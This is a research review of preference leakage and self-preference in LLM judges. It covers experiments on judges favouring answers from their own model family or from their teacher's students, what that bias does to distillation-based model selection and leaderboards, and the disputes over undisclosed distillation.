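The table compares the repaired judges with simpler alternatives, all trained on AutoJ-pairwise. The average counts the six ordinary benchmarks equally. Weight merging means training a separate judge on each teacher's data and averaging the two judges' weights.

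| Judge | *OffsetBias* accuracy | Average on ordinary benchmarks | Preferred GPT-4's answer (people: 62.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as teacher | 18.2% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 as teacher | 26.9% | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen as teacher | 36.0% | 75.0% | 67.6% |
| Weight merging, GPT-4 and Qwen | 34.0% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| AGDe-Judge, GPT-3.5 as assistant | 39.1% | 77.1% | 68.7% |
| AGDe-Judge, Qwen as assistant | 37.3% | 77.1% | 69.4% |

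The repair more than doubled the GPT-4-trained judge's accuracy on *OffsetBias*. With either assistant, the judge improved on five of the six ordinary benchmarks and lost less than two points on the sixth, RewardBench. The main drawback is the extra work, because the assistant must judge, criticize and rewrite, and the researchers must train an auxiliary model.

Much of the benefit may come from replacing GPT-4's text with the assistant's. A judge trained directly on Qwen's verdicts scored 36.0% on *OffsetBias*, close to the 37.3% for the repair with Qwen, and matched people's preferences on the MT-Bench pairs more closely than the repair did. The repair with Qwen had a clearer advantage on the ordinary benchmarks. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the repair did much better on *OffsetBias* than training on GPT-3.5's verdicts alone.

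Results for the individual stages support the same conclusion. Filtering GPT-4's examples by margin, without revising its explanations, raised accuracy only from 18.2% to 20.7%. Revising the explanations without the filter raised it to 33.5%. The full method reached 39.1% when the assistant was told to look for flaws in GPT-4's explanation before revising it, but 32.0% when it was told only to rephrase the explanation.

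The method is sensitive to the choice of threshold, which is a weakness. The repaired judge scored 27.7% on *OffsetBias* at a threshold of 0, 39.1% at 5, and 23.9% at 10. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop at 10 to a shortage of remaining examples. They compared the thresholds on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so the published figure may be somewhat optimistic. Anyone applying the method to other data would have to find a suitable threshold again.

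Because the judge learns from the assistant, it might also learn to favour the assistant's answers. Liu and colleagues checked this for GPT-3.5. People preferred its answers to other models' in 68.0% of pairs, and the repaired judge preferred them in 66.1%, so there was no sign of a new bias.

### Evidence from other trained judges

Liu and colleagues' biased judges all had GPT-4 as their teacher and Mistral-7B as their base. Other studies suggest the effect may be more general. *RewardBench 2* (2025) examined reward models, which give each answer a numerical score and so act as judges during training. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open models, favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on a different preference set did. Whichever data they were trained on, the reward models also tended to favour answers from their own base model.

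The base model's influence can be hard to remove. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different bases with identical data and settings, and the models still differed in the values they favoured. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as the gap between the win rate a judge gave its own answers and the win rate three reference judges gave them. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations reduced this gap from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The training data evidently affected what the judges favoured, although the two models may also have begun to write more alike, which would leave less difference between their answers for a judge to favour.

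Methods for training judges have changed since Liu and colleagues' experiments. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant approach is now reinforcement learning, which rewards a judge when its verdict matches a reference label. At this stage, the judge develops its own explanations instead of copying a teacher's. If a model supplied the labels, the judge can still learn that model's preferences from them.

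Many recipes also begin with imitation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) first fine-tunes its judge on a teacher's reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning. The first step made the judge less biased overall than training on verdicts alone, and the result was best with GPT-4o as the teacher. But a judge with a low overall bias rate could still prefer GPT-4o's own answers. *MR. Judge* (2025), which trains judges for answers about images, gives the teacher a hint about the correct choice before it writes its reasoning. The hint should improve the verdicts, but Liu and colleagues' filtered runs suggest that a teacher's preferences can still pass through the explanations.

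### When a judge and a student share a teacher

Suppose a developer trains a Qwen student on GPT-4's answers, then scores it with a Mistral judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts. The student and judge have different names, developers and base models, but both learned from GPT-4. Here the judge also inherits from GPT-4, a case Li and colleagues did not cover in their inheritance experiment.

Liu and colleagues did not test this case either, because their judges compared answers by GPT-4 itself, not by its students. Their result and the evidence that students pick up their teacher's style make it plausible that the judges would also favour a student, but this is an inference, and the effect could be much weaker. The judges rewarded depth and detail, and a small student may imitate GPT-4's format and tone without matching its depth or detail. A direct test would train students on answers from two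 teachers, have judges trained on each teacher's verdicts compare the students' answers, and check the results against human labels.

Until someone runs that test, it would be prudent to find out who supplied a judge's training data before treating the judge as independent. Model names alone are a poor guide, even for researchers looking for the problem. Chen and colleagues chose reference judges of different model types from the models under test to avoid preference leakage. But in a later experiment, they tested a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, apparently with DeepSeek-V3 still among the reference judges. If DeepSeek-V3 favoured that model's answers, the reference win rate was too high, and the 4.8-point self-preference they reported for the model was too low.

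## Later tests that control for answer quality

A student can score well with a related judge simply because its answers are good. Developers pick strong models as teachers, and a strong teacher may well produce a strong student, which any competent judge should prefer. A high win rate is therefore evidence of favouritism only if the test controls for answer quality.

Many reports of bias do not control for answer quality. In *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, GPT-5.2 as judge gave two GPT models win rates of 75.8% to 83.2% against strong models from other developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred its own answers to those of three rival models more than 74% of the time. These figures could reflect favouritism, or the GPT and Gemini answers could have been that much better.

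The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues show that such figures can be very misleading about bias. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the eight judges together also ranked it first by a wide margin. Qwen3.8-27B placed its own answers above only 18.8% of its rivals', yet it still ranked them slightly higher than the other seven judges did.

The preference leakage score (PLS) partly controls for answer quality because it compares two judges on the same student's answers. A better student would score higher with both judges, so quality alone can't produce a gap between them. But each score uses only two judges, so one unusual judge can have a large effect. A study with more judges per answer gives a steadier comparison.

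### A panel of four model families

*Who Judges Matters*, from September 2026, used open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. One model from each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a judge from each family then compared every pair of answers, once in each order. Four families make six pairs, so the four judges gave 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts. In the main run, no judge graded answers it had written.

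The researchers averaged each judge's verdicts over the two answer orders, so if a judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, each answer received half a win. The results form a matrix with a row for each judge and a column for each model family. Each cell shows the share of that family's comparisons that the judge awarded to it. Since every comparison awards one win in total, each row must average 50%.

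The table shows two comparisons that can reveal bias in this matrix. The Qwen judge's row shows whether that judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other families, and the Qwen column shows whether Qwen gets more support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's average support for the other families | Gap along the row | Other judges' average support for this family | Gap down the column |
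|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges have the same gap of 7.6 points when compared down the columns. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks neutral along the rows because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest. Answer quality explains part of the Qwen judge's preference for Qwen, while the Yi judge's bias towards Yi only made up for Yi's weaker answers.

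The algebra shows exactly where quality enters. Write the support that judge $j$ gives family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + b_c + \gamma_{jc}.$$

Here $b_c$ is the strength of family $c$ in the eyes of the whole panel, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from judge $j$ in particular. The strengths sum to zero, and so do the extras in each row and each column. For a family $f$, the two gaps are then

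$$\text{row gap} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff}), \qquad \text{column gap} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}.$$

Unlike the column gap, the row gap includes the family's strength, which adds 8.4 points for Qwen and subtracts 8.0 for Yi. Across the four families, ability, as estimated from the panel's wins and losses, had a correlation of 0.95 with the row gap and −0.24 with the column gap.

The average column gap, or lift, was 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The lift was statistically significant in each of the four families, though Llama's interval ran from 0.7 to 6.0 points.

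Like the gap behind PLS, this lift combines the preferences of several judges. If every judge adds $\delta$ points to its own family's win rate in each comparison, a family gains $\delta$ on average from its own judge. With any other judge, it loses $\delta$ in one of its three comparisons, the one against that judge's family, which lowers its average by $\delta/3$. The lift is the difference between these averages, $\tfrac{4}{3}\delta$, so 6.7 points correspond to about five points per judge. In the contest between the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, splitting the gap evenly gave about nine points per judge. The two effects are of similar size, although the models and prompts were different.

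### How firm the result is

The lift stayed positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, which changed the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1.

A rerun at full numerical precision, with the smaller model from each family as judge, gave almost the same lift as the main run, 6.6 points. The rerun is not a fully independent check, because it used the same answers and each family had only two models. If the larger models judged the smaller models' answers in the main run, as the rule against self-grading implies, then the judges in the rerun graded their own answers.

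The judges also changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Random inconsistency alone can't explain Gemma's rate. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Gemma must often have chosen an answer because of its position, and the panel as a whole chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

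Averaging the two orders keeps a fixed preference for one position from counting for either family, but it also discards any family preference in pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order. Among pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. This suggests that the headline figure may be low, but 21.1 points is not a better estimate, because the consistent pairs came disproportionately from some judges, especially Qwen.

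As an outside check on quality, three people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator under criteria set beforehand, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. The researchers could match 248 of these to verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, the same-family effect, measured as a coefficient on the log-odds of winning, was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them.

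The design almost guaranteed that the effect would survive a control for answer quality, so this result is not strong independent support. Each answer went to one judge from its own family and three from other families, so good and bad answers were equally common in same-family and cross-family judgments. This crossed design already protected the comparison against differences in quality, because it made quality uncorrelated with sharing a family. The slight increase in the effect is also normal, because adding a useful predictor to this kind of regression tends to enlarge the other coefficients.

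A Qwen judge might still recognize real merits in Qwen's answers that the other judges miss, in which case its extra support would be correct. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that this happens on tasks with checkable answers, where some self-preference reflects better answers. Human labels could test this if they were used differently, by taking the pairs in which people preferred the rival's answer and checking whether the family's own judge got these wrong more often than the other judges did.

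The same question applies to *PRIMEAPE*, even though it uses human labels as well as control judges. When the humans and all the judges have rated the same answers, the human figure appears in the calculation for both the related judge and the controls, so it cancels out. The result is the difference between the related judge and the controls, as in the column comparison. This shows a relative preference, but not that the related judge is further from human opinion than the controls are.

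*Play Favorites* predicts each judge's score from the human score, then tests whether the judge scores its own or its family's answers higher than predicted. Noise in the human scores does not cancel out, because noisy scores capture only part of the difference in quality. The remaining difference can make judges appear to favour strong models and undervalue weak ones. The paper's annotators had low agreement by one common measure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and its results partly fit this pattern. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to favour their own answers, while Llama 3 8B appeared to mark its own down.

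Noise probably doesn't fully explain the results, however. The main findings held when the researchers dropped the weakest models and when they replaced the human scores with those of other language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave extra credit to two older, weaker Claude models, whereas leftover differences in quality would have had the opposite effect. The finding that Llama models show no family preference conflicts less with the crossed panel than it first seems, because Llama had the smallest lift there too.

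### Familiar text as an explanation

Judges may favour answers from related models because they assign that text a higher probability. The judges in the crossed panel were open models, so the researchers could test this by computing the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

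Familiarity, meaning how probable the judge finds an answer, can explain why a judge favors answers from its own model family. Quality can't explain this, because an answer's quality doesn't change with the judge. Adjusting for the difference in probability between the two answers cut the same-family effect by 61%. Sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of being preferred by about 35% before the adjustment and 12% after it, and the remaining effect was still statistically significant. A general measure of similarity in style did not predict the verdicts.

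The 61% does not show that familiarity causes that share of the bias. In this kind of model, adding a variable can change the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Another factor, such as shared training data, could also make a related model's text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Or the judge might find good answers easier to predict, in which case the familiarity measure would partly reflect quality. A direct test would vary how predictable answers are while keeping their quality fixed.

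It is also uncertain how well the explanation applies to preference leakage. No judge in the panel had supplied training data for a candidate as part of the study. Any link between a judge and a candidate came from belonging to the same model family, and models in the same family probably share far more of their training than a teacher and a student built on different base models. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a teacher did not reliably assign high probability to its own student's text, although their GPT-2 students produced weak text.

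Li and colleagues' experiment would be a good one to reanalyse because one of its judges, LLaMA-3.3, has public weights. Researchers could calculate the probability it assigns to each student's answers and check whether its verdicts favour the more probable ones. Unfortunately, LLaMA-3.3 was also the judge that showed the least sign of favouring its own students.

### A null result with a real training link

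*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, from October 2026, included a teacher model, student models trained on its outputs, and a judge related to the teacher. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 4,000 examples of a coach giving feedback to a dental hygiene student. The researchers set aside 200 for testing and trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,800 of the rest. Each smaller set was part of the next larger one, and the researchers used a tenth of each for validation. Five judges scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities and marked whether each answer contained a hallucination, meaning an invented or unsupported claim.

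Both students learned from the same Claude-written data, so comparing them with each other couldn't reveal a preference for Claude's students. Instead, the researchers compared two judges across training set sizes, subtracting the scores given by GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no link to the data, from those given by Claude Sonnet 5.5. If Claude favoured students trained on its family's data, and more data strengthened the effect, this difference should have grown with the size of the training set for both students.

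The next table shows how the difference changed between the smallest and largest training sets. Favouritism would make the changes positive in every row except hallucination, where it would make them negative. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes zero.

| Measure | Qwen student | Granite student |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.109* | −0.053* |
| Completeness | +0.071* | −0.036* |
| Faithfulness to the scenario | −0.026 | −0.071* |
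| Relevance | +0.002 | +0.015* |
| Following instructions | −0.042* | +0.002 |
| Safety | +0.003 | −0.066* |
| Hallucination | −0.030 | +0.175* |

No measure clearly changed for both students in the direction expected from favouritism. Of the nine changes whose intervals exclude zero, three were in that direction and six were in the opposite direction. On correctness and completeness, the two students' results moved in opposite directions.

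This is evidence against a strong effect that grows with the amount of data, but it provides little evidence about preference leakage in general. The main gap in the design is that no student trained on another model's data. If Claude's scores were too high by the same amount at every training size, the difference would stay flat and the test would not detect the inflation. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

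The smallest training set may also have been large enough to teach Claude's style. It had 900 examples after validation, and each student went through them three times. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after 32 examples. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the amount of synthetic data, but they varied its share of a fixed total. Here, Claude had written all the training data at every size. If the effect depends on that share, it should not have grown with the size of the training set.

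Each student was also trained only once at each training set size. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test answers but not for variation between training runs, so they probably understate the uncertainty. For the Granite student, the difference on correctness fell from 0.200 to 0.098 and then rose to 0.148 as the training set grew. Variation between runs could produce that pattern, but a steady effect of training set size would not.

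Faulty outputs also distorted some of the results. The Qwen student trained on the full set reached the length limit in 11 of its 200 answers, mostly by producing repeated or unrelated text, while the one trained on 1,000 examples never did. Claude penalized these answers for failing to follow instructions much more heavily than GPT-6.1 Sol did. Based on the judges' average scores for these answers, that alone would account for about half of the Qwen student's change of −0.042 on this measure.

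GPT-6.1 Sol was a poor basis for comparison in other ways. It marked 39% of the fully trained Qwen student's answers as containing a hallucination, compared with 4.5% to 20% for the other four judges. A change in the difference between Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore come from either judge.

The scores from the other four judges, none of which had a known link to the training data, provide a limited check on Claude's. On correctness, Claude gave the fully trained Granite and Qwen students 0.880 and 0.869, close to the other judges' averages of 0.866 and 0.855. On faithfulness, it scored both students lower than any other judge did. These results show no sign that Claude inflated scores by a large, constant amount. But a moderate inflation could easily go unnoticed because the judges differed so much in strictness, with correctness scores for the same Granite answers ranging from 0.730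 to 0.950.

Pairwise comparisons, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, avoid this problem because a generous judge can't award a win to both answers. Ansari and colleagues collected both scores and rankings from the same judges, and the two often disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Its scoring was strict overall, but less strict for its own answers. Training a second set of students on another model's answers to the same dental scenarios, and comparing them directly with the first set, would make a much stronger test.

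### Family preference in medicine and in Indian languages

The medical study also measured same-family preference, using two recent models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher, out of eight, than judges from other families did. They caution that this preference can't be separated from self-preference, because one of the two same-family judges ranking each answer had written it.

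However, their averages allow a rough separation of a model's preference for its own answers from its preference for a relative's. Suppose that an answer's own model ranks it $o$ positions higher than the six judges from other families do, and the other model in its family ranks it $s$ positions higher. The family figure averages these two judges, so $(o+s)/2 = 1.27$. The self-preference figure of 1.22 compares the answer's own model with the other seven judges, one of which is its relative, so $o - s/7 = 1.22$. Solving these equations gives $o \approx 1.39$ and $s \approx 1.16$.

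On these figures, a model from the same family favoured an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it did. If the writer alone had favoured it, the family figure would have been about 0.6. In a ranking of eight, moving up one position means beating one more of seven rivals, so 1.16 positions equal about 17 percentage points in win rate. That is well above the 6.7-point lift in the crossed panel, which used older open models and pairwise verdicts.

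The estimate is an average over four families, and the two GPT judges, which had by far the strongest self-preference, may account for much of it. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to prefer their own family's. The study also does not show what the models in a family share, which could be training data, text that one model wrote for the other, or methods unrelated to distillation.

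Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no family effect in judges' scores for answers to community health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three models answered each question, and two of them, sarvam-m and qwen3, also served as judges. The researchers measured how far each judge's score for an answer differed from that judge's average for the question, then subtracted the same figure for people and for the other judges. The largest remaining preference was 0.035 standard deviations, and no result was close to statistical significance. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a preference of that size would change a win rate by about one percentage point.

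Language doesn't seem to explain the difference, since *PRIMEAPE* found a preference for most related pairs when it pooled seven languages. The quality of the judging may matter more. On the health questions, the original judges' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's scores and 0.18 with one another's. Most judges also used a narrow part of the scale, where a slight preference can disappear because both answers receive the same score. This can't happen when a judge has to choose between two answers.

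Belonging to the same model family may also be a poor indicator of similar scoring preferences. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges' scoring patterns, the three most similar pairs each consisted of models from different developers. The only pair from the same family, two Qwen3 models, ranked fourth.

### No direct replication yet

None of these studies repeats Li and colleagues' experiment. The crossed panel and the medical study control well for answer quality but have no student models trained for the purpose. The dental study has student models but only one teacher. As of early December 2026, no replication with newer models appears to have been published, so the direct evidence for preference leakage still comes mostly from one research group's work with teacher models from 2024.

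A replication could use the existing method. Two or more current models would act as teachers by answering the same prompts, and several student models would train on each set of answers, with repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. Each teacher and at least three unrelated judges of similar ability would then compare the students. Human verdicts on a few hundred of these comparisons would help show whether the related judges were wrong or had detected something the unrelated judges missed.

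## What it does to development based on distillation

Developers who distil a model compare many candidates before release and often use a judge's scores to decide which one to keep. Bias in those scores does practical harm when it changes which candidate they keep, and that depends on how large the bias is compared with the real difference between the candidates.

### How large a deficit the bias can hide

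Suppose a developer trains two students from the same base model, one on answers from teacher A and one on answers from teacher B, then asks A which student is better. Assume that the students are equally good, that every comparison has a winner, and that A and B each favour their own student by the same amount. The preference leakage score (PLS) then equals the gap between the two judges' win rates, and each judge accounts for half of it. Teacher A therefore gives its own student a win rate of

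$$W_A(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{PLS}.$$

The table applies this to two scores that Li and colleagues measured. The 8.9% is their average for judges from the same series as the teachers, and the 18.4% is for GPT-4o and Gemini judging their own Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| PLS | Reported result when the students are equal | True win rate that looks like a draw | Chance that a student deserving 47% comes out ahead |
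|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no bias) | 50.0 to 50.0 | 50.0% | 4% |
| 8.9% | 54.5 to 45.5 | 45.5% | 80% |
| 18.4% | 59.2 to 40.8 | 40.8% | Over 99% |

The third column assumes that the bias stays the same size when the students differ slightly. If it does, a PLS of 8.9% can hide a true win-rate deficit of up to about four points, and a PLS of 18.4% can hide one of about nine points.

The last column is for a test of 805 questions, the length of AlpacaEval 2.0. An unbiased judge would rarely put the weaker student first, but a judge with the smaller bias would do so 80% of the time. A test ten times as long would raise that to over 99%, because adding questions reduces the random error but not the bias.

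Real judges are less symmetric. In the 18.4% case, Gemini favoured its own student more than twice as strongly as GPT-4o favoured its own, measured against LLaMA's verdicts. A developer choosing between these two teachers would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one was the judge, because each preferred its own student.

The two judges could also contribute unequally to the gap behind the 8.9%. If one judge accounted for all of it, that judge's scores could hide a deficit of almost nine points and the other's none.

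### Data, checkpoints and rivals

Developers also use judges to score training data, decide on releases and rank checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that ranks models by how well they judge.

When a judge filters training data, it often picks the best of several candidate answers. If teachers A and B write equally good answers and A picks between them, a 4.5-point bias toward its own answers would mean that A wrote 54.5% of the selected answers. This bias is self-preference, since A is judging its own text. It adds to preference leakage if A later grades the student, because the student has trained on more of A's writing. If leakage is proportional to A's share of the training data, as Li and colleagues' mixing experiment suggests, this step would increase it by only about a tenth.

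Checkpoints from one training run are safer to compare because they all have the same teacher. If the judge's bias is constant across them, it cancels out and the judge can still rank them correctly. The ranking goes wrong if the student becomes more like its teacher as training continues without getting better. For example, a later checkpoint that should win 48% of comparisons with an earlier one would win 51% if its style added three percentage points. The dental coaching study looked for a related trend and found no consistent one.

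A claim to have caught up with a rival is more vulnerable to this bias, because the developer usually supports it with a win rate near 50%. If the judge is related to the student's teacher but not to the rival, a true win rate of 45.5% can look like 50%. That is a deficit of about 31 points on the Elo scale, which many leaderboards use to express relative strength. With the larger bias in the table, the deficit is about 65 points.

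### Repeated selection by the same judge

Development usually involves many rounds of selection, and each one can add to the inflation. Suppose that the candidates in a round differ in quality, with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and in how much the judge overrates them, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. If the two are independent and roughly follow bell curves, keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates produces these average gains:

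$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = \frac{c_n\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{inflation}} = \frac{c_n\,\sigma_b^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2}}.$$

The constant $c_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.16 for five draws. If $\sigma_q = 4$ and $\sigma_b = 3$ on a 100-point rating scale, each round of choosing the best of five raises true quality by 3.7 points and inflation by 2.1. If the next round's candidates inherit both gains and vary as much as before, five rounds produce a reported improvement of 29 points, of which more than 10 are inflation. Selection with an unbiased judge would have raised quality by 4.7 points per round, so the developer also loses a fifth of the possible quality gain.

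These inputs are invented to show the mechanism, and the assumptions probably exaggerate its effect. A student can become only so similar to its teacher, so later candidates should differ less in style and the inflation should level off. The students that best imitate the teacher's style may also learn the most content, in which case a judge that rewards that style would often pick the better student anyway.

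Li and colleagues did not test repeated selection, and no published study appears to have measured it for preference leakage. Researchers could run the same development process twice, once with a related judge choosing each round's winner and once with an unrelated judge, then have people compare the final models.

### The leaderboard check

Li and colleagues also looked for an effect on public rankings. They compared AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by a preview version of GPT-4, with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. The students were the 7B, 13B and 33B versions of Vicuna, an early open model distilled from OpenAI's GPT models. They ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena, while the GPT-4 judge itself ranked 1.00 place higher. Li and colleagues concluded that preference leakage affects real leaderboards substantially, and more than self-preference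 does.

The numbers are too small to support this. An average of 1.33 over three models is a total of four places, which could come from one model rising four places while the others didn't move. The three Vicuna models also share a developer and a training recipe, so they are closer to one case than to three. GPT-4's figure differs by only a third of a place and comes from a single model. A model near the top of a ranking also has little room to rise, since one in second place can gain only one position however much the judge favours it.

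Ranks are also an awkward measure, since a small change in win rate can move a model several places when scores are close. The two leaderboards also use different questions, so models can change position for reasons unrelated to the judge. A control group of equally strong models with no GPT training data would have helped separate these causes. Li and colleagues had few documented teacher-student pairs, and they explain that rescoring every entry with other judges would have cost too much.

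Li and colleagues have better evidence that the conditions for leakage were common. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as their judge and reported results for models distilled from GPT models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They also cite six research papers that used the same or related models both to produce training data and to evaluate. This doesn't show that any of those results were wrong.

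### Current practice

Some 2026 studies report both the source of their synthetic data and their judge. Banerjee and colleagues used a judge from a different family than the models that generated their training data, while the dental coaching study deliberately included a model related to its teacher among the judges.

Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, chose judges from outside the model families of the teachers and the student. The July study trained Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to summarize and label news articles. It compared three teachers: a small DeepSeek-R1 model that reasons before answering, a Llama model of the same size that does not, and the larger gpt-oss-120b, which a commercial service used along with extra synthetic data. The judges, Gemini Flash Lite, Nemotron-550B and Mistral-Small-119B, graded summaries of 93 articles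 against eight yes-or-no checks, without knowing which model had written each summary.

| Model | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 teacher | 88.6% |
| Student of the DeepSeek-R1 teacher | 75.1% |
| Student of gpt-oss-120b | 71.0% |
| Student of the Llama teacher | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 56.3% |

The figures for the DeepSeek-R1 and Llama students are averages over three training runs. The 18-point gap between them is much larger than most estimates of a judge's bias, and the scores from each of the three judges show a large gap. The gap of about four points between the DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss students is small enough that a judge related to gpt-oss could have reversed it with a bias of the size in the worked example, though pass rates and win rates are not strictly comparable.

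Chaganti also reports how much of the distance to its teacher the DeepSeek-R1 student covered, which is a common way to describe successful distillation:

$$\frac{75.1-56.3}{88.6-56.3} \approx 58\%.$$

A related judge could raise or lower this figure, because it may favour the teacher as well as the student. If the judge added five points to the student's score alone, the figure would be 74%. If it also added ten points to the teacher's score, the figure would be 56%, slightly below the original. A developer therefore can't assume that leakage always raises a student's score relative to its teacher's.

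Having the judges check each summary against the article was also sensible, because using the teacher's summary as the reference would have rewarded imitation, even with unrelated judges. The main weakness is the lack of human labels. In a control test, the judges rejected all 30 summaries paired with the wrong article, but this is little evidence of whether they favour one style over another.

The separation also relies on family names, which don't show the student's full training history. The DeepSeek-R1 teacher is a Llama model trained on the outputs of the much larger original R1, so the student learns indirectly from the original. Chaganti does not trace the judges' training data in the same way.

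All three studies are research projects with a particular interest in evaluation. They show that a small team can document which models it uses as teachers and judges, but they don't show how often commercial developers keep the two separate.

### When a model writes the test

A model can also influence an evaluation by writing the test items, even if none of the models involved were distilled from it. Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations, with a deliberate flaw in one conversation of each pair. The judge had to choose the better conversation, find the faulty turn and name the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations for the main test and ranked second as a judge.

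When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set of items from the same source material, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The new set had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first, so the exact ranks are uncertain. But both models did better on the items they wrote, and random error is unlikely to explain such a large and specific change.

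Tang and colleagues call this self-preference. A model might also find a flaw more easily if it planted the flaw itself, since its own idea of an evasive or disorganized answer shaped the item. Preference leakage, by contrast, does not depend on who wrote the items. A developer who uses one model to write the training data, write the test and grade the answers could have both problems.

### When nobody outside knows the teacher

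An outside evaluator must know which model's outputs the student model was trained on to avoid using a related judge. For several leading models, this is now disputed internationally.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It called distillation a legitimate and widely used method but objected to competitors using it without permission. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month.

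DeepSeek allegedly sent Claude some requests to grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the verdicts could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. If this is true, Claude's verdicts alone would make it a data generator. Li and colleagues found a low leakage score for verdicts used in DPO, but they did not test reinforcement learning.

The US government made broader accusations. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that companies relying on distillation "should have little confidence" in the resulting models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, according to CyberScoop's *Feds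 accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The alleged teachers include versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models.

China's government rejects the accusations. In July, its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves. After the September advisory, the ministry again called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

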